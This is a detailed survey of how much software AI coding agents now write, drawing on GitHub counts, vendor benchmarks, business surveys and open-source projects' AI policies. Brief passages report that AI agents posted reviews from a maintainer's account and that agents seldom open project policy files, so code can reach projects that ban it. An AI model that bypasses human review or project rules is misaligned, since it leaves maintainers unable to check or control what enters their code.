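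The size of the undercount depends heavily on where researchers look. Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 commits by Claude Code in an archive that runs to autumn 2025. Only 3.3% came from the agent's own account, so a study that searched only for agent accounts would have missed the rest. Developers had made almost all of those under their own names, with a signature in the description. Nobody knows how many other Claude Code commits had no signature.

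Pull requests and commit records rank the agents differently. An earlier dataset of agents' pull requests contains 814,522 from OpenAI's Codex and only 5,137 from Claude Code. In the commit records, Claude Code is far ahead and Codex has just 843. Codex typically opens a pull request, and when a developer accepts it, GitHub often squashes its commits into one, which removes the agent's name. Claude Code usually commits directly to the project, so a ranking based on either source alone would be wrong.

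A more complete count is available for infrastructure code, which sets up servers, networks and access rights. In *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) examined 349,156 pull requests to projects that use such code, from January 2025 to May 2026. An agent had opened or was openly named in 10,779 of them. In another 27,842, mostly under developers' names, only the individual commits showed that an agent had taken part. Without checking the commits, the researchers would have found 28% of these agent-assisted pull requests.

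### Pull requests on GitHub in 2026

GitHub can see private projects as well as public ones, and it published its annual report on activity across the site, *Octoverse* (2026), in October. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that agents wrote the first draft of 17% of pull requests in March and more than 40% in September. The September total was 110 million, about six times the number in March. GitHub links the acceleration, which began around June, to better models, better agent tools and more agents running on cloud machines, but doesn't say how much each contributed.

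These figures are enough to estimate how many pull requests agents did not start. Agents started about 18 million pull requests in March, a sixth of September's 110 million. If that was 17% of all pull requests in March, the total was about 108 million. In September, the agents' 110 million was more than 40% of the total, so the total was below 275 million.

| | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
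| Started by agents | about 18 million | 110 million |
| Agents' share | 17% | more than 40% |
| All pull requests | about 108 million | up to 275 million |
| Not started by agents | about 90 million | up to 165 million |

Agents' share therefore seems to have grown more because agents added new work than because they replaced people's work. If agents had only taken over work that people used to start, the figures in the bottom row would have fallen.

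Rounding doesn't change this conclusion. "About six times" could mean anything from 5.5 to 6.5, and 17% could mean 16.5% to 17.5%, so the number of pull requests not started by agents in March was between 80 million and 101 million. The least precise number is the agents' share in September, given only as "more than 40%". If it was 45%, the September figure for other pull requests is 134 million. Even if it was 50%, the figure would be 110 million, still above the highest estimate for March.

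Two other sources support the estimate. Claw Times (2026) relays a count by The Information, a technology news outlet, of roughly 4 million agent pull requests in September 2025 and more than 17 million in March 2026. The March count is close to the 18 million above. Agents also can't account for all of the growth in merged pull requests. Developers merged 1.3 billion in the year to September 2026, over 750 million more than in the previous year, when they merged 43 million a month according to heise online's *GitHub* (2025). If agent pull requests grew at a steady rate between the known months, agents opened about 420 million that year, which would be little more than half of the increase even if developers had merged them all.

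Routine bots also open many pull requests, mostly to update the outside packages a project depends on, so a pull request that no agent started wasn't necessarily written by hand. In the infrastructure projects that Barrak and colleagues studied, bots opened about a third of the pull requests that a simple search would have credited to people. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, reports that GitHub counts only agents it can detect and treats its figure as a minimum. Some of the apparent growth in pull requests not credited to agents must therefore come from agents that GitHub missed.

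A pull request that a person opened can also be full of AI-written code. Suppose people wrote half the code by hand in the 90 million pull requests that people and bots opened in March, but only 27% in September's 165 million. If the pull requests were the same average size, the amount of hand-written code would have barely changed. GitHub's figures therefore can't show whether people write less code by hand than they did in March, but they make it unlikely that the amount fell as steeply as the rise in agents' share might suggest.

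The infrastructure projects show a similar pattern over a longer period. Between January 2025 and May 2026, the monthly number of pull requests in Barrak and colleagues' data rose from 12,700 to 35,400. Agents' pull requests rose from fewer than 100 a month to 8,057, and those from people and bots together more than doubled, to about 27,000.

### How often agents' pull requests are merged

In infrastructure projects, developers merged 79% of pull requests from humans, 76% of those that disclosed an agent's involvement, and 87% of those where only the commits revealed it. The last figure does not necessarily mean that agents do better work than people when nobody knows they are involved.

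Barrak and colleagues show that the comparison is misleading because developers tend to use undisclosed agents in projects that accept more changes in general. These projects merged 86% of human pull requests, compared with 76% in other projects. Within the same project, the merge rate was 4 percentage points lower for pull requests made with undisclosed agents than for human ones, and 10 points lower for those made with disclosed agents.

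Even a 10-point gap in merge rates makes little difference to agents' share of merged pull requests. If agents open 40% of all pull requests, and developers merge 69% of those and 79% of the rest, agents account for 37% of the merged ones.

Whether a pull request is merged may depend more on who opens it than on which tool wrote the code. Among infrastructure pull requests containing the Copilot agent's commits, developers merged 87% of those that a person opened under their own name and 70% of those that the agent opened itself. Someone who submits an agent's work has probably already fixed or thrown away the worst attempts.

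That person may also have the power to merge it. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of changes meant to make software run faster, compared agents' pull requests with human ones in the same projects. Agents' pull requests were less likely to get approval from a third party, but after approval, the two kinds had the same merge rate. Where the person running the agent could also merge its work, as was common with Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, the agent's changes had about the same success as a maintainer's own. (A maintainer is someone who runs an open-source project.)

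AI also writes some of the reviews. In one of the projects, a group of AI agents wrote a review comment on 220 of 283 agent pull requests and posted it from a maintainer's account. On 162 of those 220, it was the only comment from anyone other than the pull request's author.

Self-approval might also explain why agents' changes are merged quickly. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), all five agents had shorter average merge times than people. The study suggests that agents' pull requests may be smaller and more focused, but in the infrastructure projects they were about four times as large as human ones. A merge is therefore weak evidence that a second person read the code.

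### What each method misses

The methods have different blind spots, so a low count from one doesn't necessarily contradict a high count from another.

| Kind of code | Classifier | Marks in public projects | GitHub's count of agent drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI code in a private repository | No | No | Yes |
| Chatbot output that a developer pastes in | Often | Only if the developer declares it | Probably not |
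| Autocomplete suggestions | If they make up enough of a function | Rarely | Probably not |
| AI code that a developer then edits | Less often after heavy editing | Yes, but the edits count as the agent's too | Yes, with the same problem |
| Agent code with its signature removed | Often | Only if another mark remains | Only if another mark remains |

Private code is the largest gap in outside researchers' data. Amplifying tracks public pull requests that carry an agent's mark. Its daily averages for six leading agents from May 2026 onward add up to about 138,000 on a weekday, while GitHub's September figure works out to 3.7 million a day. The periods differ and the tracker doesn't cover every agent, but such a large difference suggests that outsiders see only a small part of what agents do.

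Code pasted from a chatbot leaves no automatic record. *Developers and generative AI* studied how developers used ChatGPT before agents were common, and had to rely on commits, issues and pull requests in which people mentioned using it. This kind of research misses developers who didn't mention it. A classifier can recognise pasted code, but it can't distinguish a function that an agent wrote alone from one that a developer worked out with a chatbot over an hour.

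Signatures are also easy to switch off. Claude Code has a setting that removes them, and the Requests library's policy forbids them. If more developers remove them, the number of signatures could fall while the use of agents rises.

### How much of this is production software?

GitHub's totals include coursework and experiments, and as EconoTimes points out, they don't measure whether the software is useful.

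Most repositories are probably not production software. GitHub hosted 630 million projects in 2025, but only about 130,000, or roughly one in 5,000, met the criteria Robbes and colleagues used to find established projects. They required at least 10 stars (bookmarks from other users), 5,000 lines of code, 100 commits and some activity in the previous three months, and they excluded copies of other projects. The result shows that many repositories are small, abandoned or copied. It isn't an estimate of the share in production, because the criteria exclude software such as a company's private payment system, which has no public stars, and may admit a popular tutorial with thousands of them.

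AI agents may add to the unused code in public repositories. Replit, a website where people build apps by describing them, commits its AI's code automatically, whether or not anyone later uses the app. In an archive from December 2024, Khosravani and Mockus found Replit's signature on 385,668 commits, far more than for any other agent.

However, a small share of repositories accounts for much of the activity. Among the infrastructure pull requests, the busiest 1% of repositories accounted for between 19% and 36% of the total from each group (people, bots and agents). Counting pull requests therefore gives far more weight to busy projects than counting repositories does, although a busy project may be one where someone is experimenting with agents.

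Established projects use agents. Robbes and colleagues found agent files in 16% of the largest tenth of projects by lines of code, compared with 7% of the smallest tenth. Among the tenth with the most pull requests, the figure was 25%. Agent files were less common in the oldest tenth of projects (8%) than in the youngest (26%).

*AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (AI World, 2026) provides the closest public measure of agent use in software that people depend on. It covers a million repositories that AI World classes as critical. The share of pull requests in them with an agent as co-author rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026. GitHub recorded 17% across its whole site in March 2026. Agents may be less common in critical software, but GitHub can also detect agents that outside researchers can't, so the real difference could be smaller.

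## How use differs between firms, industries and countries

Banks, manufacturers and government departments keep most of their code in private repositories, where outside researchers can't look for traces of coding agents. Evidence about these organisations comes mainly from surveys of managers, official business surveys and firms that sell engineering statistics. Some sources count companies, some count developers and some count lines of code, so an industry can rank high on one measure and low on another.

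### Access, use and code share

A company can buy AI coding tools that few of its developers use, and developers can use the tools every day while AI writes little of their code. Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, measures access, use and AI's share of code separately. Access is the share of a company's engineers who have a licence for an AI coding tool. Weekly use is the share who use one in a given week, and frequent users are those who use one on three or more days a week. The AI code percentage is the share of code added in merged pull requests that AI helped to write.

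Adoption and the AI share of code don't always rise at the same pace. Between March and July 2026, median adoption among the companies in Jellyfish's benchmark rose from 67% to 74%, but the median AI share of merged code rose only from 27% to 28%. Jellyfish added hundreds of companies to the benchmark in that time, which may have hidden a larger rise in AI share at the companies it already covered.

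In a press release on March 17, Jellyfish (2026) reported a much higher figure from the benchmark, saying that 64% of more than 700 companies generated a majority of their code with AI assistance. A week later, it replaced that with the 27% figure because it had adopted a stricter way of counting. The old method relied only on signs that developers were using AI while they coded, while the new one also considers how much of the AI's code they accepted.

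A developer might use AI throughout a 200-line change but accept only 50 lines that it suggests. A measure based on activity could count all 200 lines as AI-assisted, while one based on acceptance would count closer to 50.

The two headlines also measure different things. The 64% is the share of companies where AI's share of code is above 50%. The 27%, from the April edition of the Jellyfish benchmark, is AI's share of code at the median company. The figures still conflict, because if the median company is at 27%, at most half of the companies can be above 50%. The 64% figure therefore cannot be right under the stricter count, although Jellyfish repeated it in a later press release that covered more than 1,000 companies.

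| Edition (2026) | Median adoption | Headline figure for AI code | Agents' share of pull requests at top adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 63% | 64% of companies generate most of their code with AI | 8% |
| March | 67% | 27% (new method) | 14% |
| April | 71% | 27% at the median company | 35% |
| July | 74% | 28% at the median company | 48% |

The last column shows how far the leading companies have moved away from the median. Jellyfish changed this definition too, but the change probably didn't create the rise. In February, Jellyfish counted pull requests that an agent had opened or added commits to. By July, it counted only those that an agent had opened, which should have lowered the figure.

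Such a wide gap between the leading companies and those in the middle may help explain why DX's AI share for April to June 2026, at 52.7%, was almost twice the Jellyfish figure. DX reports a figure across all developers, while Jellyfish reports the median company. If five equally large companies had AI shares of 10%, 20%, 28%, 80% and 90%, the median would be 28% but the average would be about 46%. DX and Jellyfish also have different customers and attribute code differently, so it is unclear how much of the difference between their figures comes from uneven use.

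### Traditional companies and technology companies

In 2025, traditional companies seemed to be ahead of technology companies in using AI coding tools. DX's *Who leads in AI adoption* covered 56,733 developers at large companies between March and September of that year. Developers at traditional companies, such as banks, healthcare providers and manufacturers, were more likely to use AI tools than those at big technology companies, and more likely to use them daily or weekly. They also reported saving more time. The difference was small among daily users, but weekly and monthly users at traditional companies reported saving about an hour a week more than those at technology companies.

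DX attributes the lead to careful planning. Regulated companies tend to adopt new tools slowly, and DX argues that this led them to introduce AI in a more organised way, with more support for developers.

Central licensing could partly explain this. A bank that has spent months approving a tool can license it for every developer at once. DX's spending figures fit this explanation. In the third quarter of 2025, the median traditional company spent about $4,300 on AI tools and the median technology company about $1,400. By the second quarter of 2026, the two were almost level, at about $43,000 and $45,000. But these are totals per company, and traditional companies may have spent more in 2025 only because they had more developers. DX also points out that developers with a licence don't necessarily use the tool.

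The evidence for training is a little more direct. The job-search site Indeed raised AI adoption among its engineers from 25% to 97% after it created a self-paced course and worked with managers to get people through it. Indeed set a target for completing the training but never required anyone to use AI. But the case has no comparison group, and adoption passed 90% across DX's customers anyway. It also doesn't explain why traditional companies would lead, since a technology company can run the same course.

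A reader of DX's newsletter suggested that the result might come from the choice of companies, because the data cover only DX's customers. A slow-moving, regulated company that pays to measure its developers has probably already approved an organised programme to improve their work, and would be likely to introduce AI successfully. Traditional companies without such a programme are less likely to appear in the data.

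BNY, a large American bank, used DX's surveys to find out where its engineers lost the most time, then built AI into each step of their work, from planning and code review to testing and compliance. The programme covers more than 8,000 engineers, but that figure does not measure how much of their code AI writes.

The reader's objection is hard to dismiss, because the effect it describes would produce the same result even if planned rollouts made no difference. DX's finding is good evidence about traditional companies that invest in measuring their developers' work, but weak evidence about other banks and manufacturers. The comparison also counts any use of AI tools, and most of the period came before autonomous agents were common. A bank could have had more developers using autocomplete while a technology company used agents to write more of its code.

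### Throughput by sector and size

According to Reock, traditional companies still had higher adoption in the first quarter of 2026, and larger companies were ahead of smaller ones. By the second quarter, adoption was above 90% across the industry, which left little room for differences. DX began comparing sectors by how much code they merged instead.

TrueThroughput is the number of pull requests merged per engineer per week, adjusted for the complexity of the changes. At technology companies, it rose from 1.5 in the third quarter of 2025 to 2.1 in the second quarter of 2026, an increase of 40%. At traditional companies, it rose from 0.97 to 1.2, or about 24%. Organisations with fewer than 100 engineers merged about 2.2 pull requests per engineer, compared with 1.2 at those with 750 or more.

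Traditional companies and the largest organisations had the same throughput, and many companies may belong to both groups. DX reports sector and size separately, so it is unclear whether traditional companies merge less code because of their industry or because they are large. Size could be a factor because large companies in any industry tend to have more approvals and more teams to coordinate.

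The results also differ widely between traditional industries. Financial services had the lowest throughput of any industry, which DX attributes to regulation and compliance checks. Healthcare, which also has strict rules, had the highest, ahead of software companies. Some of DX's healthcare customers may be young firms that make medical software, whose developers work much like those at other start-ups.

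A company with low throughput may still use AI heavily. Traditional companies merged fewer pull requests before AI tools arrived, and in 2025 they still did, even while using AI more. Developers in financial services rated the quality of their software higher than developers in any other industry. A bank and a start-up could have the same AI share of code even if the start-up merged twice as many changes, or they could merge the same number with very different AI shares. DX's 52.7% figure combines all developers, so it doesn't show in which industries AI writes the most code.

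### Which companies have moved to agents

The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed managers and staff about AI in May and June 2026. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) report that about two in ten respondents said their organisations were scaling coding agents, meaning they had gone beyond experiments and pilots. The share was 31% at organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, which implies roughly 14% at smaller ones, given the number of respondents in each group.

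This result and Jellyfish's original figure, later revised, that 64% of companies wrote most of their code with AI could both have been true. Jellyfish counted code written with any AI assistance, including autocomplete, while McKinsey asked about agents. A company where all developers used autocomplete and one team was testing agents could have counted toward the 64% but not toward McKinsey's two in ten.

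Jellyfish and McKinsey also studied different organisations. Jellyfish's customers employ enough engineers to need software for tracking them. McKinsey's 1,719 respondents came from 97 countries, many industries and many parts of their organisations, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. Some of those organisations probably write very little software, so they have little reason to scale a coding tool. A respondent in marketing may also not know which tools the programmers use.

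McKinsey's own figures vary greatly with the wording of the question. Another question in the same survey asked about AI agents in each part of the business, and only 10% of respondents said their organisations were scaling them in software engineering. For this question, McKinsey defined agents as systems that can plan and carry out several steps autonomously. Some respondents may not have thought their "coding agents" met this stricter definition.

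Technology companies are far ahead on the stricter question, at 31%. Without the 208 technology respondents, the average falls to about 7%. DX's 2025 finding points the opposite way, but the two results are compatible. DX measured how many developers used any AI tool at companies that all had developers, while McKinsey measured how many organisations had moved to agents.

McKinsey also asked whether organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with agentic coding tools. The answers give a rough comparison of industries in which few other figures on coding agents exist:

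| Industry | Decided to build instead of buy | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | 41% | 199 |
| Healthcare payers and providers | 39% | 47 |
| Financial institutions | 36% | 148 |
| Advanced manufacturing | 27% | 95 |
| Insurance | 19% | 40 |
| Public and social sector | 17% | 71 |
| All industries | 32% | |

Some of these differences are unreliable because the groups are small, with about 12 people in the public sector and about 8 in insurance. The gap between technology and advanced manufacturing is more reliable, but it doesn't measure how much code AI writes. A respondent could answer yes because an agent had built one small tool, while a manufacturer whose agents write half the code in its products would answer no if it had never considered buying that software.

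The gap between large and small organisations in their use of AI agents is widening. Among organisations with revenue above $1 billion, the share scaling agents in at least one part of the business, such as software engineering or customer service, rose from 27% in 2025 to 40% in 2026. At smaller organisations it stayed at 22%. Larger firms can spread the cost of security checks and training over more developers, but cost had limited the use of coding agents at only about one in ten organisations.

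Use also varies within companies. In August 2026, Jellyfish found that the heaviest users of AI coding tools cost their employers at least ten times as much as the median developer. It also found that only AI tools had reviewed 0.7% of merged pull requests at the median company and at least 3.5% at the leading ones.

### Agents' public pull requests by industry

Amplifying's *Coding Agents* took a sample of pull requests that agents made to public code over three weeks in May and June 2026 and sorted them by industry. Of those it could classify, 41.7% were in AI and machine learning, 11.7% in developer tools, 6% in finance, 5.5% in gaming and 2.4% in healthcare.

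More than half of this activity came from people building AI or tools for other programmers, partly because these developers often publish their code and banks rarely do. Much of the finance category may therefore consist of trading programs and budgeting apps written by individuals.

The percentages also don't measure the AI share within each industry. If 6% of agents' pull requests are in finance, agents are unusually common there when finance produces 3% of all public pull requests and unusually rare when it produces 12%. Amplifying's industry table doesn't include each industry's share of all public pull requests, so it can't support this comparison.

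### What official surveys measure

National statistics offices choose their samples more carefully than software vendors do, but they ask about AI in general rather than coding tools. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to about 200,000 businesses. A company counts as an AI user if it has used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. A furniture maker that writes advertisements with a chatbot would answer yes, even if people wrote all its software by hand.

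According to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, 24.6% of US businesses used AI in late September and early October 2026, up from 17.3% the previous November. The share in healthcare and social assistance rose from 18.1% to 27.6% over the same period.

AI use varies widely by sector. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the national rate at 19.8% as of early May. The rate was 39.7% in information, which includes software publishers, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and about 14% in retail. Manufacturing ranked in the lower half of sectors in a special set of questions the bureau asked over the winter, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*.

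Manufacturing may be catching up with other industries in its use of generative AI. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) compares workers' use of the technology in five large industries. Use was highest in finance and professional services but grew fastest in manufacturing.

Comparisons over time need care because the Census Bureau changed its question about AI use in November 2025. Until then, it had asked only about AI used to produce goods or services. The change lifted the measured rate from about 10% to about 18% (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). A chart that joins the two series would show adoption nearly doubling, although most of the jump came from the new wording.

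The national rate also gives a shop with two employees the same weight as a company with 20,000. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study of the winter questions, finds that 18% of firms used AI, but that these firms employed 32% of workers. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, between 50% and 60% used it. Company size helps to explain why nearly nine in ten of McKinsey's respondents said that their organisations used AI, since more than a third of the respondents worked for companies with revenue above $1 billion.

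Larger firms have higher rates of use throughout the census data. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) uses the October 2026 release to average the rate over six rounds of the survey. The average was 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees, 33.5% for those with 100 to 249, and 23.8% for those with 20 to 49.

Part of this difference would exist even if employees everywhere were equally likely to use AI. Suppose each worker has a 1% chance of using it, independently of the others. A firm with 4 workers then has about a 4% chance of having at least one user, while a firm with 250 has about a 92% chance. In practice, employees don't decide independently, and the person answering the survey may not know about every user. Even so, a yes from a large firm is weaker evidence that its typical employee uses AI than a yes from a small one.

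The census figures can't be converted into a share of code written by AI. Among firms that use AI, 57% use it in three or fewer business functions. The census ranking of sectors resembles McKinsey's, with technology near the top, so the two probably reflect some of the same differences in how readily companies adopt AI. But a sector with few AI-using firms can still contain software teams that rely heavily on agents.

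### Differences between countries

The United States led in Daniotti and colleagues' study of Python code from the end of 2024, with an AI share of 29%.

By mid-2026, developers in East Asia relied on agents the most. JetBrains found that 32% to 35% of professional developers there, particularly in China, Japan and South Korea, had agents write more than 80% of their code. In Europe and the United Kingdom, about 16% did.

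East Asia may have moved ahead in the 18 months between the two studies, but the studies measured different things. Daniotti and colleagues counted AI code of any kind in public Python projects, while the JetBrains figures cover only code that developers produced with agents for work. Daniotti and colleagues also trained their classifier on code from OpenAI's models, so it may have missed some AI code from China if developers there mainly used Chinese models.

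Differences in programming languages are unlikely to explain the gap between regions in the JetBrains survey. Developers who mainly used Go, JavaScript or TypeScript said agents wrote 54% to 55% of their code on average, compared with 48% to 51% for Java and Python. C and C++ developers relied on agents less, but a region would need a very unusual mix of languages for language alone to give it twice as many heavy users as another.

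Experience doesn't seem to explain East Asia's higher figure either. About a quarter of senior developers had agents write more than 80% of their code, close to the 22% of all developers who did. Even if every developer in a region were senior, the region would be well short of East Asia's figure if they used agents as much as senior developers elsewhere.

Some of the gap could come from how people answered. "Fully generated by AI agents" may not have meant exactly the same thing in each of the survey's languages, and pressure from managers to use AI may vary between regions. These effects would have to be large to explain a twofold difference.

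The share of heavy users is also a poor guide to the average share of code that agents write in a region. Suppose that in one region a third of developers have agents write 90% of their code and the rest have agents write 20%. In another, a sixth have agents write 90% and the rest have agents write 45%. The first region has twice the share of heavy users, but its average agent-written share is lower, at about 43% compared with about 53% in the second.

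DX has some regional data on companies, but it measures how often they deploy new versions of their software. Companies based in Silicon Valley had the sharpest increase by the second quarter of 2026. European companies started from a higher level and changed little over the last two quarters. This would fit a slower move to agents in Europe, but DX assigns companies to regions by their headquarters, so a European bank's programmers in India would count as European. The JetBrains survey would count them as Indian.

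## AI-written code in commercial products and infrastructure software

Some of the differences between firms may come from the kind of software they build. Commercial products, such as SaaS products and phone apps, are sold or offered to the public. Infrastructure software, such as operating systems, databases and cloud platforms, is what other software runs on. The two overlap because companies also sell infrastructure. Based on the available figures, AI seems to write a smaller share of infrastructure code than of commercial product code.

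### How the code differs

The best-documented infrastructure software is the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most web servers and all Android phones. Linus Torvalds started it in 1991 and still decides what enters the main version. By November 2026 it had 41.6 million lines, 31.4 million of them code and the rest comments and blank lines, according to Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026).

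| | Typical SaaS product | Linux kernel | Flight-control software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main languages | JavaScript, TypeScript, Python, Java, Go | C | C, C++, Ada |
| Age | Often under 15 years | 35 years | Often decades in service |
| Size | Thousands to millions of lines | 41.6 million lines | Up to millions of lines |
| Tests | Mostly automatic, on the maker's own servers | Partly automatic, but some faults appear only on particular hardware | At least one for every requirement |
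| Cost of a serious fault | An outage, which the maker can often end by restoring the old version | Crashes or security holes on machines the developers don't control | Possible loss of life |
| Who approves a change | A colleague, or sometimes nobody | The maintainer of that part, then Torvalds | Independent reviewers, under a regulator's oversight |

Several of these differences could make AI less useful for infrastructure. Language models learn from public code, which contains far more JavaScript than Ada. An agent can read only a small part of a very large codebase at once. It also relies on failed tests to correct its mistakes, so it gets no warning of a fault that appears only on a device where it can't run tests.

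### Project types and programming languages

In a Sonar survey, 88% of developers said they use AI for prototypes, 83% for non-critical internal software, 73% for customer-facing applications and 58% for business-critical or mission-critical services.

The share of respondents who use AI for critical services (58%) may be lower than the share for internal software (83%) because some respondents never work on critical services, rather than because developers are more cautious with them. If 30% of respondents had no such services to work on and therefore answered no, the 58% would be 83% of the rest, the same share as for internal software. The percentages also count anyone who uses AI, however little. Critical services aren't the same as infrastructure either, since an online bank's payment service is critical to the bank but is a commercial product.

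JetBrains measured how much code agents wrote, but it grouped developers by their main programming language, not by what they build. Agents wrote the largest share, 54% to 55%, for developers who mainly use Go, JavaScript or TypeScript. C and C++ developers relied on agents least and wrote 38% of their code by hand.

This pattern fits a gap between commercial and infrastructure software, because JavaScript is widely used for websites and C for operating systems. But language is only a rough guide to the type of software. Kubernetes and Docker, which run and manage programs on cloud servers, are infrastructure written in Go, while many commercial games use C++. Go and JavaScript developers report similar shares of agent-written code, so working on infrastructure may not in itself limit the use of agents. Go also manages memory automatically, which prevents some of the worst faults in C code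 and makes an agent's mistakes less dangerous. However, JetBrains didn't report what the Go developers were building, and many of them may work on SaaS products.

Company figures don't separate commercial products from infrastructure software either. Google's 75% covers all its new code, from phone apps to the systems that run its data centres. Google has said that engineers approve what AI generates, but it has described this review only in general terms. Snap's 65% is closer to a figure for a commercial product because Snapchat is its main business, but that figure may also include code for its servers.

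### AI in the Linux kernel

Linux kernel developers email each proposed change, called a patch, to a public mailing list. The maintainer of that part of the kernel reviews the patch and, if it is good enough, passes it on to Linus Torvalds. Every patch needs a "Signed-off-by" line, in which a person certifies that they have the right to contribute the code. *AI Coding Assistants*, the kernel's guide for contributors, forbids AI agents from adding this line. The person submitting the patch must review any AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it.

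When the guide first appeared, with version 7.0 in April 2026, it also asked contributors to put an "Assisted-by" tag on patches that AI had helped with, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). Corbet (2026), in *Re: [PATCH RFC] coding-assistants*, reported on July 1 that 706 commits in the first test version of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total, had the tag.

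The 5% figure almost certainly understates AI use. Corbet described the disclosure rule as widely ignored, and the kernel developer Christian Brauner wrote in the same discussion that most people outside the core group don't disclose their AI use. At least one maintainer removed the tags before applying patches, according to the exchange over Brauner's *[PATCH] coding-assistants* (2026). TNW's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked* adds that the rules exempted trivial uses of AI. If contributors tagged one in four AI-assisted patches, the true share in July would have been about 20%.

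The maintainers dropped the tag requirement at a meeting in Prague on October 8, 2026, according to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026). Future tag counts will therefore be even less useful for measuring AI-generated code.

It is also hard to separate AI that reviews code from AI that writes it. In August, Torvalds attributed an unusually large number of late fixes to AI tools that review the kernel. The kernel's current guide requires an assistant that finds a bug to write the fix as well, on the grounds that it nearly always can. The assistant must also try to reproduce the bug, test the fix and commit it with a detailed description, though it must never send anything itself. TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo* infers from Torvalds's remarks that people still write the patches, but a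 fix made under this guide is agent-written code, even if the work began as a review.

By November, Torvalds considered AI's part in the fixes so ordinary that he planned to stop mentioning it, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026). In BPF, which lets small add-on programs run safely inside the kernel, developers were fixing bugs faster than people reported new ones. Torvalds thought most other areas had not reached that point.

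The kernel is also growing faster. Version 7.4 had a record 19,671 commits in its merge window, the period of about two weeks when Torvalds accepts new work. *Linux 7.4's Merge Window is Huge* (Rudra, 2026) reports that AI may not be the only cause. Developers expect maintainers to support 7.4 for years, which gives them a reason to get their work into it. Linuxiac adds that much of the first test version's apparent size came from Coccinelle, an older tool that rewrites code using fixed rules, not a language model.

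People could be writing as many commits as before even if AI's share has risen sharply, because the total has grown so much. Corbet's figures imply about 14,000 commits in the 7.2 merge window, of which about 13,400 had no AI tag. If AI had assisted a third of the commits in 7.4, about 13,100 would have been made without it. Both counts overstate how many commits people wrote without AI, because some of those in 7.4 came from Coccinelle and some of the untagged commits in 7.2 must also have involved AI.

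### Projects that ban or limit AI code

Some infrastructure projects have much stricter rules than Linux. In April 2026, OpenJDK, which develops the main open-source version of Java, banned contributions that contain AI-generated content. The ban also covers documentation, pull requests and emails, but developers may still use AI to analyze, debug and review code, according to Techzine's *Oracle bans AI-generated contributions to OpenJDK*. GraalVM, a related project for running Java programs, accepts AI-assisted contributions. Oracle backs both projects, and contributors to both sign the same legal agreement, according to InfoQ's *Oracle's OpenJDK Bans Generative AI Contributions While Oracle's GraalVM Allows Them* (2026).

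The two projects do related work and have access to the same AI tools, so the tools' capabilities are unlikely to explain the opposite rules. In Open Source For You, Sai Rahul Poruri, who heads the software organisation FOSS United, attributes OpenJDK's ban to concerns about intellectual property, not to safety or the burden on reviewers. A language model can reproduce someone else's code without the user noticing. If the owner later objects, the project may have to remove that code and rewrite whatever depends on it.

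QEMU, which simulates a computer in software and helps cloud platforms run several virtual machines on one server, had banned all AI-written contributions for the same reason. Bonzini (2026), in *[PATCH v2] docs/devel*, proposed in May to allow AI for mechanical changes, bug fixes of up to 20 lines, documentation and tests. The project could remove such changes fairly easily if a copyright problem emerged. Core code would stay off-limits unless a maintainer agreed in advance.

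Bonzini also cites the burden of review in his proposal. AI makes patches easier to produce without making them easier to understand, and a reviewer can no longer assume that the author has thought through every line. Peter Maydell, another QEMU developer, replied that the review and copyright concerns need different rules. A maintainer can choose to take on extra review work, but a copyright problem affects the whole project, so one maintainer shouldn't be able to grant an exception. Michael Tsirkin suggested that a maintainer could judge when code was too specific to QEMU to be a copy of anything.

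QEMU relaxed its ban in December 2026, according to OpenNET's *Проект QEMU разрешил ограниченный приём изменений, созданных при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report. Contributors must mark any AI-generated parts, and only people may write to maintainers or submit changes. The project postponed a decision on large AI-generated changes because its developers had not agreed.

Other projects have also loosened their rules. Prakash's *Debian AI Vote has Divided the Community* (2026) reports that the Debian project, which makes a widely used operating system built on the Linux kernel, voted in August to allow AI-assisted contributions. Three months later, Libreboot, which makes the software that starts a computer before its operating system loads, replaced its total ban on AI code. Its new policy aims to reduce AI-generated contributions but allows exceptions when necessary, according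 to Linuxiac's *Libreboot Reverses AI Code Ban, Adopts Reduction Policy* (2026).

Many bans on AI-written code remain. In November 2026, the online catalogue Open Source Says No listed 22 projects with bans, including the Redox operating system and Servo, which displays web pages inside other programs. The bans differ in scope. The maintainers of stb, a collection of small C and C++ libraries, refuse even code that AI has only reviewed. Meilisearch, a search engine that developers build into their applications, bans AI-generated content in external contributions, but the ban doesn't cover its own staff.

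Posch (2026) writes in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that most open-source projects have banned or heavily restricted AI contributions. The policies that Hora and colleagues studied suggest that outright bans are less common than that. About half required contributors to disclose AI use, and projects would have little reason to require this if they rejected all AI contributions.

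Bans are also hard to enforce. Open Source For You cites a Peking University study in which coding agents, without help, opened the relevant policy files 3.5% of the time. A developer could therefore submit an agent's patch to a project that forbids AI-written code when neither the developer nor the agent has checked the rules.

### Safety-certified software

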